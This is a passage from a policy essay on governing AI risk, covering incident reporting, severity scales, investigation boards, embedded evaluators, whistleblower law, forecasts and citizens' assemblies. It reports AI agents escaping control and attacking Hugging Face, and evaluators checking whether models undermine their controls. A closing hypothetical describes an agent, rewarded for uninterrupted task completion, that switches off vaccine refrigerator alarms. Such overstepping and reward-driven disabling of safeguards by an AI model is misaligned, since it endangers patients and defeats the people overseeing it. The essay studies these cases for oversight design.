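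Breyer proposed a small group of civil servants with experience in several agencies, protection from political pressure, and authority to shift effort from smaller risks to larger ones. EPA's experts had ranked 31 problems in 1987 but had no authority to shift effort among them. Breyer expected the public to come to trust the group if it did its work well.

A similar approach could help with AI's everyday harms. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes a system in which many regulators each handle part of the problem but no single body co-ordinates them, which leaves some people without redress when AI harms them. A central body could notice, for example, if nobody was checking software that flags workers for discipline.

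The body would do much worse on the loss of human control, because its ranking of that risk would depend on whether the government had appointed experts who think of AI as a tool or as an agent. It would also have to recruit from a field in which the companies employ many of the best-informed people. Even without being bribed, an official who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may come to see the industry's problems as the public's. Rules on shareholdings and later jobs reduce this danger, but they also leave fewer candidates who understand the systems.

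### Counting costs and benefits

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the article on availability cascades, is more concerned with how officials decide than with which body decides. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he recommends cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate a rule's total costs and the harm it would prevent, then compare the two. In *Misfearing* (2006), he argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. Both errors come from *bounded rationality*, the limits on people's time, information and powers of reasoning. Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify more regulation as well as less, and might have justified more for radon. Sunstein thinks officials should respond to voters' values but not to their mistakes about facts.

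Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and experts disagree about the probability of the gravest AI risks. Suppose a safety rule would cost $5 billion a year and halve the annual chance of an AI disaster that would do $2 trillion in damage. If that chance is 1%, the rule prevents an expected $10 billion in damage a year, twice its cost. If the chance is 0.01%, the rule prevents an expected $100 million, a fiftieth of its cost. Well-informed people hold both views, so the result depends mostly on what the analyst believed at the start.

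Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* gives a partial answer. It favours guarding against the worst outcome when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create serious dangers of their own. That seems sensible for AI, but somebody still has to decide what cost is too high.

### Fears that express values

In the 1987 review that identified dread as the main influence on perceived risk, Slovic also concludes that laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do. It includes legitimate concerns that expert assessments usually omit, such as whether people accepted the danger voluntarily and whether it is fairly distributed. Slovic therefore wants experts and the public to inform each other.

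For AI, this means the public has a strong claim to decide what counts as harm and who may impose it, but a weaker claim to judge how likely harms are. Laypeople's estimates of the risk of human extinction differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on how researchers asked the question, so a government could hardly base a rule on those estimates.

In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of *Laws of Fear*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that the book mistook disputes over values for errors of reasoning. Their evidence was cultural cognition, the tendency of group values to shape beliefs about risk. For example, someone who distrusts big business might read an account of AI agents breaking into a company and see a grave danger, while someone who dislikes government interference might read the same account and see a technical fault. Better statistics would not settle their disagreement,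 because they are also arguing about who should hold power.

Kahan and colleagues conceded that the best defence of expert cost-benefit analysis might be that it hides the clash of values, and so keeps the law out of a divisive fight over whose way of life the state endorses. They also admitted that they had not solved the hard problem of designing procedures that respond to the public, remain rational and respect people with different worldviews.

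Sunstein replied that cultural cognition results from bounded rationality, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic answered that worldviews also shape experts' assessments, and that anyone truly committed to democracy cannot simply dismiss popular fears as bounded rationality.

Both sides could be right about the same person, since someone can copy a belief from friends and still care about what it expresses. For beliefs about AI, it helps to separate the factual claims from the moral ones. "AI will probably kill everyone by 2030" is a factual claim, and it doesn't become more likely when a majority believes it. "No company should take that chance with my life without asking me" is a claim about consent, on which AI researchers have no special authority. Unfortunately, people often mix the two. "These companies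 are too reckless to be trusted with this" combines a prediction, a moral judgment and perhaps party loyalty.

### Joining analysis to deliberation

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, proposed alternating analysis with public deliberation. Affected people help decide what the experts study, the experts study it, and both groups then discuss the results, which may raise new questions for the experts. The committee thought an agency could get the science right and still fail by studying the wrong thing.

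The public can influence what experts measure without doing the research themselves. Analysts studying software that screens job applicants would probably, on their own, measure how often it rejects qualified people. Applicants might ask whether anyone corrects a mistake once they complain. The analysts could then measure how many rejections are reversed on appeal and how long that takes.

This approach fits AI better than leaving everything to experts or to opinion polls, because it gives each group the questions it is best placed to answer. But it depends on analysts having evidence to work with. If a company keeps its test results to itself, citizens and outside experts have little to deliberate about. Most of the remedies that governments and companies were trying in 2026 were attempts to supply the missing evidence.

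### Reporting incidents and grading them

Compulsory incident reporting would narrow the gap between public and expert views by giving outsiders some of what insiders know and by producing records that do not depend on what journalists found interesting. California, New York and Illinois have all included incident reporting in laws they passed on the most capable AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked for "clear incident-reporting rules" in federal law.

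The usefulness of a reporting law depends on how it defines an incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senate Bill 53 did not cover OpenAI's July incident. Under that law, a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. A definition based on injury leaves out events that do little harm but reveal the most about future danger.

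California has since begun to extend its rules. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in November. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

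Nuclear regulators have a good way of grading harmless but worrying events. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Regulators consider harm to people and the environment, but also damage to barriers inside the plant and the loss of safety layers. An event that hurts no one can reach level 3 if it leaves a plant with no safeguards to spare. Three Mile Island was rated level 5, although it probably killed nobody.

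An AI scale could likewise have one grade for harm and another for failed safeguards. The Hugging Face attack would get a low grade for harm and a high one for failed safeguards, which might have helped people decide between "nothing happened" and "AI has gone rogue". Setting the levels would be harder than it was for reactors. Engineers know fairly well how many safeguards stand between a stuck valve and a meltdown, but nobody knows how many stand between an escaped agent and a catastrophe. Companies that grade their own incidents will also be tempted to grade them low. And no reporting rule helps with a harm that nobody notices, such as an unfair rejection by a hiring tool.

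### Investigating the causes

After an incident is reported, someone still has to find out why it happened. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates crashes and recommends changes. Its investigations provide feedback similar to the kind that helped the Turkish helicopter pilots judge risks accurately. Independent investigations of AI incidents could settle some arguments about how likely harms are, and stop a company from learning only the lessons that suit it.

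But investigators cannot make anyone act on their recommendations. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board made 50 recommendations. Almost 22 months after the crash, lawmakers had agreed to require equipment that shows civilian pilots where nearby aircraft are, but were still arguing over the rules for military aircraft. That is slow for an accident with a well-understood cause, in a field where regulators have decades of practice.

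In 2026, the United States had no equivalent of the NTSB for AI. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it could see only what OpenAI agreed to show. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in November members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents. An earlier board for cyber incidents began work in 2022 and lasted until January 2025, when the government dismissed its members, so a new board would need more secure appointments.

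It would also need the power to demand records and to stop companies from deleting them, even by accident. OpenAI's staff accidentally deleted the agents' messages in July. AI investigators would have one advantage over crash investigators, because they can often run the same model again under slightly different conditions, as AISI did after its own incident. They would have to do this before the developer changed or retired the model.

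### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company might notice a danger before it causes an accident, while investigators arrive only afterward. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

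There is a strong case for having external evaluators work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development, so no such test could have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's habits, such as whether it monitors every internal use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those habits.

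Anthropic had begun bringing in independent evaluators by mid-October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promises that METR will publish its results, and requires evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and equipment, although Anthropic can insist on redacting certain sensitive findings.

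OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

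Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

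Apollo's publication terms are better than its access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material but cannot ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something it cannot confirm independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI runs it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's commitment.

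Access would close the knowledge gap between insiders and outsiders only for the few outsiders who get it, and everyone else would still have to trust those few. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful once evaluators have access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests.

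Bank supervisors also work for the government, while AI evaluators work at the companies' invitation. A company may not invite back an evaluator that embarrasses it. This is the industry's own form of capture, and refusing payment does not fully prevent it, because the evaluator still needs access to do its work. Amodei called on governments to require the same access at other companies, and his November essay included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

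So far the US government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and several technology executives signed a voluntary agreement that provides for independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

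*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX set dates for their promises. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise to hire them by signing a contract on 31 December.

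### Protecting people who speak up

Evaluators may not know what to ask for, and employees can tell them. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal to punish an employee for reporting a danger. California's law includes some protection, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards that critics had wanted. The law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have little protection.

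Better protection for insiders would change how much listeners can infer from a warning or from silence. In the earlier example of an insider who gave up valuable shares to speak, a warning raised a listener's belief in the danger from 10% to 53%, and silence lowered it only to 6%. Suppose protection makes it easier to speak up, so that 80% of insiders warn about a real danger and 10% about an imaginary one. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 of them dangerous, listeners would hear 80 justified warnings and 90 unjustified ones, so a warning would raise belief to 47%. Silence would lower it to about 2%, because only 20 of the 830 systems that drew no warning would be dangerous.

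Each warning becomes slightly less persuasive, but the absence of warnings becomes much more reassuring. That seems a good trade-off for a regulator, who has to worry about dangers nobody reports. It would do less for a public that already distrusts the companies, unless someone independent checks the whistleblower's report.

### Publishing forecasts with their spread

Forecasts are the cheapest remedy because they mostly require experts' time. The Forecasting Research Institute already publishes its panel's predictions, and MIT's Delphi study gave intervals along with its averages. Both are research projects that officials are free to ignore. A government could instead commission such forecasts before each major decision and publish the whole range of answers.

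The range of estimates matters because two panels with the same median can call for different policies. Suppose eleven experts all put the chance of some disaster between 3% and 7%, with a median of 5%. On another panel, five experts say less than 1%, one says 5%, and five say more than 30%. The first panel gives the government a usable estimate. The second panel disagrees so widely that some of its members must be badly wrong, and research to find out which ones might be more useful than an immediate rule.

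Publishing the spread would also stop advocates from citing only the number that suits them, or at least make it easier to notice when they do. It would not make the numbers right, and even an accurate forecast cannot settle how much risk the public should accept.

### Asking citizens who have had time to think

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are meant to answer that question. In an assembly, a small group selected by lot to resemble the population hears from experts, discusses an issue over several meetings and writes recommendations. A deliberative poll usually has more participants. The organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, then repeat the survey. A similar group that doesn't deliberate serves as a control, in case the news changes people's opinions.

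In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* applied this method to a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. It had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of the companies that build and use such systems. These are good subjects for laypeople because they are the ones who apply for jobs and housing.

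The samples limit what such an event can show. If all four groups were simple random samples, the national participants and their controls would have to differ by about nine points on a yes-or-no question, and the Colorado participants and theirs by about 18, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Surveying the same people twice makes smaller changes detectable, which is one reason to ask the questions both before and after the discussion.

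Deliberation can move opinion much further than that. Between 1996 and 1998, electric utilities in Texas held eight deliberative polls with their customers. On average, the share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%, and for energy efficiency from 43% to 73%. Customers evidently had not worked out their preferences before anyone explained the choices. Electricity is more familiar than AI, though, and the experts who briefed the customers could describe power plants that already existed. The Harvard audience's average estimate of the risk from AI moved by only six points, but they had listened mainly to one speaker.

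Large changes in opinion also raise the suspicion that the organisers steered people. Whoever writes the briefing decides which options seem normal, and a control group can't reveal this because it never reads the briefing. Organisers usually ask advisers from opposing sides to approve the materials. They could also give half of the groups a briefing written by a different team. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, readers would have reason to trust both less.

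Some people want to use assemblies for much bigger decisions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to give citizens' deliberation a central place in international AI governance. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, discusses the idea with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. A global assembly would address the complaint about consent better than anything else discussed here. But nobody would have to obey it, and a company that disliked its verdict could object that its members were not elected.

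Governments have some experience with smaller citizens' assemblies. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience* describes a panel that finished its work in November 2026 after three sessions. The panel was not about AI, but the same process could be used for it. Although three sessions is quick for a government, it is very slow for AI, where the whole alarm over agents took about two months. Assemblies are therefore better suited to lasting questions than to emergencies. One such question is which decisions a machine should never make alone. Amodei gives the need for public deliberation as one reason to slow AI development.

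Participants may also reach conclusions that organisers don't expect, and more public involvement may not always mean more caution about AI. In a Collective Intelligence Project survey of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. The survey was partly deliberative and did not represent any country's population.

### Could more disclosure make things worse?

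Nearly all of these remedies make more bad news public, which can increase alarm. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR, the assessment worried people in the field and led to calls for new regulation. Someone who thinks people already fear AI too much could see this as a drawback of letting evaluators publish.

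Some alarm is justified. If the companies are close to having AI build its own successors with little human help, an evaluator should tell the public before an accident happens.

The objection is stronger when disclosure misleads. Suppose AI causes 100 reportable incidents a year and companies voluntarily disclose 20 of them. A new law raises that to 90. A newspaper could accurately say that reported incidents had risen to four and a half times their previous level, although AI had become no more dangerous. Regulators can prepare for this by announcing beforehand that the count will jump and by publishing rates, such as incidents per million hours of work by AI agents. These steps will not prevent every misleading headline, but they will help readers check the claims.

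### One incident from beginning to end

Suppose 40 clinics use the same AI agent to book appointments and order supplies. Alarms from the vaccine refrigerators keep interrupting its work, so in 12 clinics it switches them off. In three of those clinics, a refrigerator then breaks down and staff throw away 300 spoiled doses. Nobody seems to have been harmed.

Two of the three managers blame the refrigerator and buy another. The third checks the agent's log, finds that the agent had disabled the alarm, and reports this to the regulator, because the law covers failed safeguards as well as injuries. The regulator tells all 40 clinics to check, and they find the other 11 cases. The regulator gives the incident the lowest severity grade for harm and a high one for safeguard failure.

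A newspaper runs the headline "AI agent silences hospital alarms", which is nearly true. On the same day, the regulator publishes both grades and the figure of 12 clinics out of 40. It also warns that in the nine clinics where no refrigerator obviously failed, a refrigerator might have warmed up overnight and cooled again, and patients can't feel whether a vaccine has worked. Public concern now helps the clinics get money for tracing and retesting patients.

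Investigators obtain the logs and replay the task. The agent disables the alarms in 30 out of 100 runs, but never when its instructions explain that the alarms protect medicine. The developer's engineers conclude that the clinic chain wrote poor instructions. An evaluator who works inside the developer searches the training records and finds that the developer had rewarded the model for finishing tasks without interruptions. The developer removes some details of its training method from the published report, but it can't remove the evaluator's finding.

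An engineer then tells the regulator that a colleague had noticed the same behaviour before release and that managers had postponed a fix. The engineer works on billing software, so a narrow whistleblower law might not have protected this disclosure. Without the disclosure, the investigators would have blamed the training and missed the decision to release the model anyway.

The regulator asks a panel of forecasters how likely it is that an agent will kill someone within five years by disabling a safety device. The median answer is 20%, but a quarter of the panel say less than 5% and another quarter say more than 60%. Because the forecasters disagree so much, the regulator pays for more testing and temporarily requires a person to approve any change to a safety alarm.

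Making the rule permanent would take up clinic staff time and lengthen waiting lists, so the regulator asks 200 randomly selected residents to consider the choice over three weekends. They support the rule. They also ask that clinics tell patients when an agent is managing their care, which no expert had suggested. The regulator makes the rule permanent, rejects the request about telling patients, and publishes its reasons. The legislature can overrule both decisions.

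This all began when one manager opened a log. If that manager had also blamed the refrigerator, the clinics would have bought three new refrigerators and left the agent running.
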